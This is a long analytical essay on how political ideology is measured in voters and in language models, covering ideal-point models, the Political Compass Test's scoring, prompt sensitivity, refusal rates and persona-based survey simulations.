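| Cut the minimum wage to $5 an hour | 1 | Oppose (liberal) | Oppose (liberal) |
| Give citizenship to all unauthorized immigrants | −1 | Oppose (conservative) | Oppose (conservative) |
| Deport all unauthorized immigrants | 1 | Oppose (liberal) | Support (conservative) |
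| **Estimated ideal point** | | **0** | **0** |

When every question has the same discrimination, the estimate depends only on how many conservative answers a person gives. Both voters give two, so both score 0, the midpoint of the scale, even though one rejects all four proposals and the other wants a very large change on each issue.

The two voters' answers differ, but their scores don't show it. Under the model, a person at 0 has an 88% chance of choosing each of the centrist's answers, so the centrist's whole pattern has a probability of 0.88⁴, or 60%. Two of the other voter's answers have a probability of only 12% each, which lowers the probability of that whole pattern to about 1%. A second dimension for immigration would separate the two voters, but it would not show whether someone opposes a $20 minimum wage out of concern for employers' freedom or for the jobs of low-paid workers.

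### Which kind of moderate is more common?

Fowler and colleagues used this difference in fit to sort the apparent moderates in American surveys. They had more than 280,000 respondents, nearly all from 2012 to 2018, with at least 20 policy questions per survey. Their model divides people into three types. "Downsians", named after the economist Anthony Downs, follow the ideal-point formula. "Conversians" have genuine opinions that the liberal-conservative line describes badly, and each gives the conservative answer to question *j* with probability *λ<sub>j</sub>*. "Inattentive" respondents choose each answer with probability one half.

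The model classified 72.8% of respondents as Downsian, 20.7% as Conversian and 6.5% as inattentive. Downsians still made up more than half of respondents near the middle of the scale. Fowler and colleagues concluded that many people with mixed answers are genuine centrists. As a check, they looked at a survey that had asked about abolishing the minimum wage and about raising it to $15. Downsians in the middle of the scale were the most likely to reject both.

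Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, argue that the model itself produces this result. The formula gives every Conversian the same set of probabilities, so the type can hold only one cluster of like-minded people. If that cluster is libertarian, the type can't also include people who are left-wing on economics and conservative on social questions, and the model usually counts them as Downsians near the middle. In geometric terms, the model classifies people by whether they are closer to a line or to one of two points, and most people will be closer to the line because it covers more positions.

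Broockman and Lauderdale tested the model on 15,000 simulated people, each answering 75 questions on 15 topics. A third were designed to be non-ideologues, with views on each topic unrelated to their views on any other. The model still classified three-quarters of them as Downsian. Among the people it classified as moderates, non-ideologues outnumbered those whose views really followed the line by about two to one, although every group held the same share of moderate views on individual issues. In another test, the simulated data kept only the sample sizes and correlations of the real surveys and contained no separate types of people. The model found about as many Downsians as before.

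This is a convincing case against the 72.8%, but it does not show that centrists are rare. As evidence that they are, Broockman and Lauderdale cite Broockman's 2016 finding that, on a typical issue, only 18% of voters support a policy more moderate than both parties' policies. Strength In Numbers (2026) reports newer evidence from Blue Rose Research, which asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal political party and used a language model to group the replies. Most self-described moderates fell into left-wing, right-wing, anti-system or affordability-focused groups, and few into centrist ones. However, people describing an ideal party mostly reveal their priorities, and someone who cares most about the cost of living may hold centrist views on how to reduce it.

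Broockman and Lauderdale say that settling the question would require asking the same people several questions on each issue, including moderate options, and interviewing them repeatedly. Fowler and colleagues' minimum-wage check, a small example of asking twice about one issue, supports their side, though only 770 people answered both questions. Aldahoul and colleagues find that language models' moderate overall scores reflect partisan positions that offset each other. Repeated questioning is easy to do with language models.

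Repeated interviews allow researchers to split an answer into three parts. If *y<sub>ijt</sub>* is the answer that person *i* gives to question *j* at time *t*, then

*y<sub>ijt</sub>* = *β<sub>j</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *α<sub>j</sub>*) + *ν<sub>ij</sub>* + *ε<sub>ijt</sub>*.

The first term is what the ideal point predicts. The second, *ν<sub>ij</sub>*, is a lasting departure from that prediction, such as a conservative's steady support for abortion rights. The last is whatever changes between interviews. Researchers need more than one interview to separate a lasting departure from a passing one. A 2018 study by Lauderdale, Chris Hanretty and Nick Vivyan, which used repeated interviews, attributed only about a quarter of the stable variation in public opinion to liberal-conservative ideology.

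### Hierarchies and networks

Some methods try to preserve the relationships between beliefs that are lost in a score. In 1985, Mark Peffley and Jon Hurwitz proposed a hierarchy in which, as Joseph and colleagues summarize it, general beliefs lead to increasingly specific ones. A general belief that the state should help the poor might lead to support for public housing, which might lead to support for a particular housing bill. Two specific opinions can then go together because both come from the same general belief. Freeden's account also has general and specific levels, but adjacent concepts help to give the core its meaning, so influence runs in both directions.

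Andrei Boutyline and Stephen Vaisey (2017) model beliefs as a network, which need not be hierarchical. Each belief is a node, and the links are statistical associations across a population. Boutyline and Vaisey also treat social identities as components of ideology, so calling oneself a conservative can be a node alongside opposing a tax. One simple measure of a node's centrality is the total strength of its links.

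Converse published all the correlations among his seven issues and party preference, which is enough to calculate this total for his data. Among candidates for Congress, the question about government or private business in housing and power has the second-highest total, 3.09, just behind federal aid to education at 3.22. Among the public, the same question has the lowest total of the eight items, 0.61, which means it was almost unconnected to the public's other opinions. The question about guaranteed employment has the highest total among the public, 1.43.

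But this was also the question on which the public's answers were least stable, and random error weakens all of a node's links. A low total may therefore mean either that a belief is isolated or that the question measured it badly. A belief with a high total isn't necessarily part of the core in Freeden's sense, since an ideology might easily survive without an opinion that correlates with many others.

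In Warncke and colleagues' method, the response item network (ResIN), each node is a single answer instead of a whole question. This should help represent centrists, because an answer such as "Leave the minimum wage as it is" can have its own links to other answers. A correlation between questions treats that answer as a halfway point between raising the wage and cutting it.

### From a population to one mind

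All these networks describe populations. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, surveyed 376 American adults and found a correlation of 0.58 between wanting the government to prioritize climate change and believing that more guns are bad for society. Quite possibly, none of the respondents had ever connected the two subjects. They may have picked up both opinions from the same party or friends.

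A correlation of zero can be just as misleading. Suppose half of a population thinks immigration strengthens the welfare state, and therefore supports both or neither. The other half thinks the two compete, and supports only one of them. If each half divides evenly between its two options, the correlation between support for immigration and support for the welfare state is zero across the population, even though everyone has a firm view of how the two are related.

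Converse acknowledged that his correlations could not reveal much about the structure of any individual's beliefs. But he rejected the idea that ordinary people had well-knit but idiosyncratic systems, because such people would have given stable answers and most did not. This argument is weaker if much of the instability is measurement error. The 2018 estimate weakens it further, since it implies that about three-quarters of the stable part of people's opinions lies outside liberal-conservative ideology. However, stability alone doesn't establish a system, because a person can hold twenty stable but unrelated opinions.

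More direct evidence comes from changing one belief and checking whether others change too, as Coppock and Green tried to do. Converse describes an earlier experiment by the psychologist William McGuire, who scattered the parts of a few logical arguments through a long questionnaire for students without saying that they were connected. A week later, the students' answers to the same questions were more consistent. Apparently the questionnaire had led them to consider the beliefs together, so a researcher who measures structure by asking many related questions may create some of it.

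Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2013) use cognitive-affective maps, which can represent one person's thinking as a set of concepts, the links between them and the feelings each concept arouses. Two people might both connect taxation with the state and the state with security, but one may find the state comforting while the other feels threatened by it. An analyst can draw a map from what one person says, without correlations from a population. Drawing it requires interpretation, as Freeden's method does, and Joseph and colleagues note that research on inferring ideological patterns from discourse remains limited and hard to extend to new settings.

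## What does a political compass test reveal about a language model?

Researchers who study language models have mostly used an online quiz called the Political Compass Test, which is quicker than the interpretive work of mapping how one person connects their concepts. It has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each, and there is no neutral option. The website then scores them from −10 to 10 on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. "Libertarian" here means only opposed to authority in social matters, so a left-libertarian may want high taxes.

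### From a statement to a coordinate

The website does not publish its scoring rule. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, inferred it by submitting 372 sets of random answers and fitting a linear model to the resulting coordinates. Each answer adds a fixed number of points to one axis, and the coordinate is the sum. Eighteen statements affect the economic axis and 43 affect the social axis. The remaining statement, about restricting "predator multinationals", affects neither.

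Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the coordinate by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement and 0.47 for a social one. Each economic statement counts for more because there are only 18 of them, compared with 43 social ones, and each set totals about 20 points (18 × 1.11 ≈ 43 × 0.47 ≈ 20).

To test a model on the statement about free markets, a researcher might ask for its opinion, list the four answers as A to D, and tell it to reply with only a letter. The researcher keeps the model's probabilities for the four letters and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the statement has the average economic weight, agreement counts as right-wing, and the four answers are evenly spaced.

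| Answer | Points | Probability | Points × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | −0.56 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Disagree | −0.19 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Agree | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Strongly agree | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | **−0.09** |

A researcher who takes the most probable answer records "disagree", which scores −0.19. One who uses all four probabilities, as Debevc and colleagues do, records −0.09. If the other 17 economic statements gave the same results, the first researcher would place the model at −3.3 and the second at −1.7.

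### The left-libertarian lean

In January 2023, Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte placed ChatGPT at about (−7, −5), well inside the left-libertarian quarter of the compass. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) reports that David Rozado's studies from 2023 to 2025 found a leftward lean in 24 models across 15 political tests. The early findings were largely about GPT-3.5. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 12 studies that had given the test to language models by February 2024. All 12 tested a version of GPT-3.5, and only five tested any other model.

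Researchers have since found the same lean in many other models. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave all 62 statements to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scored each answer from −2 to 2. All six averages were on the left, from −0.42 for Llama 4 Maverick to −1.23 for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Barmettler cites a 2026 study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which 96.3% of models landed in the left-libertarian quadrant.

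The lean also appears outside the quiz. Barmettler asked 66 models 67 policy questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice website. All the models clustered to the left of the average member of parliament, though they were nearest to two centrist parties. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) examined which arguments eight models raise in free text and also found a left-libertarian lean. Barmettler's data end in March 2026, so later models may differ.

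The direction of the lean has been consistent for several years, but its size is much less certain because a model's coordinates depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions.

### Forced answers, paraphrases and free text

Ten of the 12 studies in the 2024 review used a forced choice, a prompt that makes the model pick one of the listed answers. Röttger and colleagues objected that if a model would not normally take a side, the side it takes when forced to is weak evidence about the model. They gave ten models the statements and the four options without telling them to choose. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a usable answer, and the fourth GPT model gave only one. A version of Mistral 7B gave usable answers most often, 75.8% of the time.

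In a sample of 100 of the unusable answers, the models argued for both sides in 63, argued for one side in 22, and refused in only six. In 95, they stressed that they could not express an opinion.

Röttger and colleagues then added increasingly forceful instructions, from telling the model to answer only with the label to warning that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The two GPT-4 models still gave almost no usable answers. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped complying when the instructions included threats. One version of Mistral answered every statement regardless of the instruction. Which models a researcher can score therefore depends partly on the instruction.

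The two models that answered most reliably were tested with ten wordings of the opening question, for instance one asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". GPT-3.5's score moved from (−1.5, −1.9) under one wording to (−3.2, −4.4) under another, and Mistral's from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). Both scores stayed in the left-libertarian quarter, but each moved about three points, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's chart for 2020. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral to 14.

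Finally, they asked the same two models for free text, such as a blog post, still telling them to take a clear stance. GPT-3.5 reversed its usual multiple-choice answer on 19 statements and Mistral on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. On the economic axis, about two-thirds of the changes were towards the right. On the social axis, 85% of GPT-3.5's changes and 69% of Mistral's were towards the libertarian end.

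Such a one-way pattern looks more like a tendency to agree with listed statements, or to disagree in essays, than a change of political view. This tendency affects the two axes differently. In the scoring rule that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed, agreement counts as left-wing for nine economic statements and right-wing for the other nine, so indiscriminate agreement roughly cancels out. The social statements split unevenly, 12 to 31. A model that always strongly disagreed would therefore score in the middle of the economic axis but 4.36 points from the middle of the social axis.

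Debevc and colleagues describe that result as authoritarian, but other evidence suggests the opposite. In Röttger and colleagues' study, reversals towards disagreement mostly moved scores towards the libertarian end. When Debevc and colleagues told models to accept each statement's premise, agreement with several statements rose and social scores moved 0.59 to 3.12 points towards the authoritarian end. Either way, a habit of agreeing or disagreeing can be mistaken for a position on authority.

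### Which changes move the score?

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, collected 2,693 test results from four small open models, varying the prompt, the settings that control how software picks tokens, and the models' training. The wording of the prompt affected the results a good deal, but only one of the settings had a significant effect, and only on one model.

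Further training also changed the models' scores and, surprisingly, neutral data did so at least as often as political data. Kamal and colleagues trained each model on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four kinds of task. Neutral data significantly changed the social score in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and political data did so in 13. Each kind of data significantly changed the economic score in 11 of the 16. They found similar effects with another quiz, 8 Values.

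They argue that reading mathematical formulae wouldn't change anyone's politics, so the tests may not be measuring politics in models. But they didn't test any people, and Converse's respondents often changed sides between interviews without anything like that to prompt them. Counting significant changes also doesn't show whether political data caused larger ones. Still, a researcher who trains a model on partisan newspapers and sees its score change can't assume that the newspapers' politics caused it.

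The finding about settings also needs careful interpretation, because Debevc and colleagues found that at low temperatures, a model's uncertainty between answers shows up as greater sensitivity to the prompt. At temperature zero, a small change in wording can switch the model's answer when two answers are almost equally likely, so repeating a single prompt would make the answer look more stable than it is.

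They sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer symbols, option order and other features for each of eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They also reversed the options and the symbols, so that a habit of choosing the first option or the letter A would cancel out. The larger models still leaned left-libertarian. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, stayed close to the centre even though it preferred an extreme answer on nearly four-fifths of the statements, because its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction exactly half the time, as expected by chance. Gemma 3 27B had a clear left-libertarian lean, but only about 70% of its answers on each axis pointed that way, and its coordinates don't show which statements it answered the other way.

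Changing the language often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) reports larger differences on its own measure, where zero is neutral. The average stance was −2.49 in Portuguese and 1.22 in Northern Sotho, though many languages' results were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some of these differences may come from the questionnaire and not the model. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) points out that machine translation can introduce errors that change a statement's political stance.

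Asking for an explanation first may also change the score. When Debevc and colleagues had models write an answer before choosing an option, scores moved 0.65 points to the left and 0.72 points towards the libertarian end. With only 12 matched prompts per model, however, they could not rule out chance. The models that Röttger and colleagues tested moved to the right on economics when they wrote freely, so no single correction will convert one format's scores into the other's.

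*Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared multiple-choice answers with free-text responses, using politicians' social media posts. In 1,460 cases, Gemma 3 12B gave the same answer to at least four of five multiple-choice prompts. Its free-text response to the post took the same stance in only 59.8% of them. A model can therefore answer consistently in one format but take a different stance in another.

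### Declining to answer

Forcing a choice hides how often a model would rather not make one. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, allowed models to answer 105 statements in free text and used another language model to sort the replies into four levels of agreement plus "prefer not to answer". They then split the probability of an answer *a* into two parts:

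Pr(*a*) = Pr(the model responds) × Pr(*a* | the model responds).

One item response model, like those political scientists use to estimate ideal points, places a language model on a scale of reluctance to answer. A second uses only the answers the language model gave to place it between left and right.

ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) declined to answer 92.55% of the time, leaving about eight answers per run of 105 statements. A small Llama model declined 55.02% of the time. Wachter and colleagues trained liberal and conservative versions of both models, which declined between 0.42% and 12.56% of the time. They concluded that ordinary models are much less ideological than earlier studies had claimed.

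That conclusion goes too far. The ordinary Llama model scored as balanced because it fell between versions that had learned to be partisan, but a mildly partisan model could also fall there. And a model that doesn't answer whether it agrees with a statement about welfare may still favour one side when it summarizes a debate about it. Still, keeping the two parts separate is an improvement, because a lean based on eight answers deserves less confidence than one based on 105.

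Refusal rates also vary between more recent models. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of Barmettler's questions about Swiss referendums when he asked in German with a brief summary, while most of the other eight models answered nearly all of them.

### Questionnaires built on survey research

Another response to these problems is to write a better questionnaire. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the Political Compass Test for loaded statements, irrelevant ones (such as "Astrology accurately explains many things") and a lack of documentation on its development and testing. The paper takes 27 statements from the World Values Survey, which researchers have used and refined for decades.

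They also started from Converse's view that the ideas in an ideology depend on one another, and inferred that a model that argues for both sides has no measurable lean. To check for this, they had GPT-4 write a paraphrase and a political opposite of every statement. They put all three versions to 11 models with ten different introductions, and did the same with the compass statements for comparison. For statements on side *d*, left or right, the score is

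Bias<sub>*d*</sub> = (*A* − *D*) / (*A* + *D* + *N*),

where *A*, *D* and *N* are the numbers of answers that agree, disagree and stay neutral. The overall score is (Bias<sub>right</sub> − Bias<sub>left</sub>) / 2, which runs from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. A model that agrees with everything scores 1 on each side and therefore 0 overall, so a habit of agreeing can't create a lean.

No model was clearly on the right. In all three open families, tuned models scored to the left of their base models, whose scores were near zero but very uncertain. GPT-4 was close to the centre. GPT-3.5 leaned left on both questionnaires, and further left on the compass statements. The two questionnaires ranked the models similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.60 on cultural questions and 0.71 on economic ones. If there were no ties, these values would mean that the questionnaires put about 80% and 86% of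 pairs of models in the same order.

Reversing a statement exactly is hard. One World Values Survey item is a statement in favor of a strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections. Faulborn and colleagues reversed it into a statement in favor of a democratic leader who works cohesively with parliament and answers to the people. Someone who wants parliament to obstruct the leader could reject both statements.

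In *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, Nikolaev (2026) avoids this problem by placing two opposing policies on a five-point scale, so that respondents cannot support both. He also chose questions that divide people within the same political camp, such as whether to keep nuclear power and how to regulate sex work. Models rarely chose the neutral midpoint and were often incoherent, but when they took a stance, they agreed with one another remarkably often. Results like these can reveal differences that a left-right score would miss, such as a split between two models that both support higher taxes. They also make it harder to interpret the models' shared left-libertarian score as a settled outlook, since their answers to more specific questions are often incoherent.

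### What the score leaves out

GPT-3.5 agreed that people who are able to work but refuse to should not expect society's support, and also that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for. Faulborn and colleagues present these as opposite responses produced by the framing. But a person can consistently believe both if they think of welfare as an exchange in which society supports everyone who is willing to contribute. In Freeden's terms, reciprocity would then be a concept adjacent to welfare that limits its meaning. GPT-3.5 mentioned contributing to society in its first answer and equality in its second. Its answers may have reflected this combination of concepts, or it may have agreed with whatever statement it was given. Asking about someone who refuses work and then falls ill would help to distinguish these possibilities.

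The compass has a similar problem with the meaning of freedom. The statement "The freer the market, the freer the people" links freedom to markets, and respondents can only accept or reject that link. A liberal like Hobson, a socialist and a conservative could all reject it, each with a different idea of freedom, and the test would move all three the same distance to the left.

Better items could partly fix this. For instance, someone who rejects the statement about markets but agrees that "nobody is free who cannot afford a doctor" probably counts poverty as a constraint. But the questionnaire's writer has to anticipate the possible meanings, and each new statement also relies on a particular meaning.

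In the reconstructed scoring, switching between the extreme answers moves the score by 0.57 points for the most heavily weighted social statement and 0.36 for the least. The statement about astrology therefore counts at least 60% as much as any statement about authority. The weights are also the same for every respondent, although a concept at the core of one ideology may be peripheral in another. Estimating the weights from people's answers, as ideal-point models do, would show which statements best predict answers to the others, but not which concepts matter most to a given respondent. Items that put two values in conflict would be more useful for that. A researcher could ask whether to close fee-paying schools if doing so made opportunities more equal but left parents with less choice, then vary how much equality would be gained and how much choice lost.

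Changing the test's items cannot fix the problems caused by adding up the answers. A model can score in the centre because its answers are moderate or because its extreme answers on opposite sides cancel out, as they do for some voters. The sum also mixes which side a model takes with how strongly it takes it. When Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to answer as a centrist, the share of extreme answers on economic statements fell from 61% to 21%, while the share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%. The model had mostly softened its answers without changing sides. Readers could see this in the individual answers, so the remedy is to publish those with the coordinates or to score more dimensions.

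### Comparing versions

These faults matter less to someone who only wants to know whether a model has changed. A compass test has 62 short questions, and anyone can repeat it. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that fixed answers miss much of a model's reasoning but defends the test as a "consistent and tractable basis for large-scale comparison". The study by Sakhawat and colleagues, as Barmettler reports it, supports this defence. In their data, differences between models explained over 90% of the variation in results, while the phrasing of the prompt explained under 2%.

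This is compatible with the large shifts that Röttger and colleagues found. If the models in a sample are far apart, rephrasing explains little of the overall variation, but it can still reverse the ranking of two models that are one point apart. Using the same wording for both doesn't entirely solve the problem, because Kamal and colleagues found that the effect of a prompt changed after further training for some models. A fixed protocol should therefore average over several wordings and orders.

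*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) uses the test to compare GPT-4.1 with versions of it that had received further training. The study presents each statement twice, once with the agreeing options first and once with the disagreeing options first, averages the two sets of probabilities, and submits the most probable answers to the official website. Kamal and colleagues' results suggest also testing a version trained on neutral text. If its score moves as far as the others' scores, the politics of the training data are probably not the cause. If its score does not move, the researcher can check which of the 62 answers changed in the other versions and question those versions further about them.

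## Do a model's positions hang together across issues and settings?

Checking which answers changed between two versions of a model is most useful if changes in some answers help predict changes in others. Converse looked for such connections in voters' answers. Aldahoul and colleagues compare voters and language models most directly, because they place both on the same scales.

Aldahoul and colleagues gave 43 models three roles. As legislators, the models voted on 1,221 bills and resolutions that had reached the floor of Congress since 2007. As judges, they decided 1,749 Supreme Court cases from 2006 to 2026. As voters, they answered 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. The researchers then estimated the positions of people and models together, leaving out a few models that often refused or answered erratically.

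| Role | Comparison group | Where the models fell |
|---|---|---|
| Legislator | 1,327 members of Congress | Across nearly the whole gap between the two parties |
| Judge | 16 Supreme Court justices | All to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy |
| Voter | 60,000 survey respondents | All on the Democratic side, some beyond the average strong Democrat |

The voter scale comes from principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that captures the most variation between respondents. The scale captured 32% of that variation, so it leaves out most of the differences between respondents.

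Aldahoul and colleagues therefore also scored each issue separately, with 0 for the average strong Democrat and 1 for the average strong Republican. The median voter is near 0.3. About half of the models' issue scores are below 0 and about 3% are above 1. GPT-4o scores between −0.52 and 0 on all eight issues, but Claude 4.6 Sonnet scores −0.24 on government spending and 1.05 on gun control. Mistral Large scores −0.46 on immigration and 0.84 on policing.

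They conclude that models look moderate overall because strongly partisan positions on different issues cancel out, as they may for many apparently moderate voters. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the models look moderate mainly as legislators and judges, while the issue scores come from the voter role, in which every model leans Democratic. Some positions offset each other in that role, but not enough to put any model in the centre.

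Each issue score also rests on only about six questions on average. Aldahoul and colleagues repeated the exercise with the 2024 survey, and the scores on guns seem to reflect lasting positions. All five models that scored above 1 on gun control in 2022 scored at least 0.99 on the 2024 questions about guns and police. But on abortion, Claude 4.6 Sonnet went from 0.70 to −0.21 and GLM 5 Turbo from 1.26 to 0.08. The models hadn't changed, so these shifts must come from the different questions or the different voters who set each year's scale.

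These data are also poorly suited to measuring constraint across models. Thirty-two of the 39 models had the same healthcare score, −0.21, in 2022. If nearly all models give the same answers about healthcare, those answers can't predict how the models differ on anything else.

### What does the variance score measure?

Aldahoul and colleagues also measured the inconsistency of every voter and model as the variance of their answers, coding each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1. The median voter scored 0.79, strong partisans averaged 0.61 and the models averaged 0.60. They concluded that the models were about as consistent as strongly partisan voters.

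The variance of any set of numbers is the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean. The squares of +1 and −1 are both 1, so if *m* is the mean of the codes,

variance = 1 − *m*².

If a share *p* of the answers is conservative, the mean is *m* = 2*p* − 1 and the variance is 4*p*(1 − *p*). The score therefore depends only on how one-sided the answers are. Suppose two models each give eight conservative answers out of 46. One gives all eight to questions about guns and policing, and the other spreads them across eight issues. Both have a mean of −0.65 and a variance of 0.57, although the first model's answers are much easier to predict.

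High scores are equally ambiguous. A strict libertarian who gave conservative answers to 23 economic questions and liberal answers to 23 social ones would score 1, the maximum. Someone who tossed a coin for every question would average 0.98.

Aldahoul and colleagues used the same score to compare three base models with their tuned versions. For each model, they report the variance, the number of valid answers and a rounded percentage of conservative answers. If the percentages are shares of all 46 questions, these figures imply the following counts.

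| Model | Version | Conservative answers | 1 − *m*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | Base | 17 of 41 | 0.97 |
| Falcon 3 | Tuned | 9 of 42 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 12 of 46 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Tuned | 8 of 46 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Base | 21 of 45 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tuned | 9 of 46 | 0.63 |

All six results match the published variances. On the voter scale, the tuned versions were 1.0 to 3.4 points to the left of their base models, close to the average strong Democrat. When a model already gives mostly liberal answers, its variance has to fall as its share of conservative answers falls. The lower variance is therefore another measure of the leftward shift, not separate evidence for Aldahoul and colleagues' suggestion that tuning also makes a model's ideology more coherent. For Llama, the whole change amounts to four fewer conservative answers, and the variance would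 have fallen by the same amount whichever four had changed.

Their second measure of inconsistency has a similar problem. It uses the uncertainty of each ideal point in the two-parameter model. If *y<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for a conservative answer to question *j* and 0 for a liberal one, the answers affect the estimate and its uncertainty only through the sum

Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *β<sub>j</sub>y<sub>j</sub>*,

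where *β<sub>j</sub>* is the question's discrimination. Two respondents who answer the same questions and have the same sum get the same uncertainty, even if they disagree on most issues. A better measure would be the probability of a model's whole pattern of answers given its estimated position. Political scientists already use this to tell centrists from voters with offsetting views.

The comparison with politicians is weaker still, because Aldahoul and colleagues measured politicians and models differently. For legislators and justices, they measured how often each sided with their own party or bloc, and the median variances were 0.19 and 0.30. Models have no party, so their variance was based on the balance between siding with Republicans and with Democrats. The medians were 0.66 for bills and 0.99 for court cases. A variance of 0.99 means that a model's votes split about 55 to 45. Aldahoul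 and colleagues note that the descriptions of bills and cases rarely make clear which side is conservative, so an even split may show only that the models failed to identify that side.

### Reliable answers and a consistent outlook

Before testing whether a model's answers are consistent across issues, researchers have to establish that it gives the same answer when the wording changes. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) separate these two requirements in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*. They say a model has a political bias if it reliably prefers one side of a policy, and a political worldview if its preferences are also consistent across policies.

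They took 239 statements from voting advice questionnaires in seven European countries. For each, they wrote three paraphrases, a negation and a statement with the opposite meaning. They also reversed the order of the answer options and collected 30 responses to every prompt. They repeated this procedure with six versions of the instructions and, within each version, counted a model's stance on a statement as reliable only if it stayed the same under all the other changes.

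Llama 2 70B, the largest of the six models, was about as consistent across paraphrases as six students who took the same test, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 against their 0.90. It was less consistent than the students when statements were negated. A consistent respondent should reverse their answer to a negated statement, which gives a negative kappa. The students scored −0.69 and Llama only −0.36, so the model must often have accepted both a policy and its negation, or rejected both.

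Ceron and colleagues looked only at the reliable answers and found that the larger models mostly supported environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society. The models also supported law and order, which is usually a right-wing cause, and took no clear side on restricting migration. The researchers concluded that the models had political biases but no consistent worldview.

This conclusion partly depends on treating left and right as the only ways to organize political views. A person can support generous welfare and strict policing because she thinks the state should protect people from both poverty and crime. In Freeden's terms, security would be adjacent to welfare, and her positions would fit together. The mixed answers on migration are better evidence that positions lack structure because they concern a single issue, though someone could coherently want to admit more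 refugees and fewer workers.

The reliability test also removes the statements that a model answers inconsistently, so the remaining answers may make its positions look more stable than they are. All six models are several generations old, so the specific findings may not apply to current ones.

### Simulated voters who follow the party line

Researchers can also have one model play many people and correlate the answers, as Converse did with the answers of real respondents. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, did this with Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They gave each model personas, or descriptions of people, that matched real respondents to three American surveys in age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.

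The simulated voters' opinions were more closely connected than those of real people. Correlations between answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' healthcare, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strong, and party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. Members of the same party were also too alike. On one survey, the spread of answers within GPT-6.1 Sol's simulated parties was 41% of the human figure.

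These findings are related. Suppose party explains 10% of the variation in answers to each of two questions, and nothing else connects the answers. If each party leans the same way on both questions, the correlation between them is √0.10 × √0.10 = 0.10. If a model triples party's share to 30%, the correlation rises to 0.30, even though the model has added no direct link between the two questions. Much of the excess correlation could therefore come from personas that follow their party label too closely.

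Bang and colleagues cite several similar results, including a study by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers' answers were too strongly correlated across questions. The most capable model they tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, had the most extreme results, but it also answered all of a persona's questions together, while the other models answered them separately. McGuire's experiment with students suggests that seeing related questions together can make people's answers more consistent, and the same may be true of models.

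The usual remedies, such as a higher temperature, a longer life story or an instruction to avoid stereotypes, weakened the correlations mainly by adding randomness. They reduced the consistency of Qwen's repeated answers to 33–59% of the level for people asked again ten days later. Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of values and lasting disagreements with its party on particular issues. They also adjusted the answers so that each party's totals matched those of other real respondents to the same survey. With these changes, Qwen's repeated answers were 95% as consistent as people's, and the correlations between unrelated issues were only about 10% too strong.

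The models have apparently learned which positions go together in American politics, and they follow these groupings more strictly than most Americans do. But these findings all concern personas given a party label, so they don't show that a model's answers are equally connected without one.

### Does changing one position change others?

Coppock and Green tested whether changing one belief changes others, and a similar experiment is easy to attempt with a model. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B play personas based on 3,309 respondents to an American survey. Each persona named a belief important to it and a related belief, then chose an unimportant belief from a list. A second copy of the model spent a 30-turn conversation trying to make the persona more extreme about the important belief.

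Every five turns, the researchers asked how much the persona cared about each belief, how much time and money it would give to support that belief, and whether it would go to war for it. The persona's commitment to the important and related beliefs rose together, while its commitment to the unimportant belief stayed low. Seckin and colleagues read this as a sign that the beliefs were interconnected.

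However, the related beliefs are often close to paraphrases of the important ones. One persona's important belief was "Satisfying jobs make a big difference to overall well-being", and its related belief was "Meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness". The unimportant beliefs were trivial, for example that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. A stronger test would include a belief that matters to the persona but is unrelated to the conversation. If commitment to that belief also rose, the persona might have become more fervent about everything.

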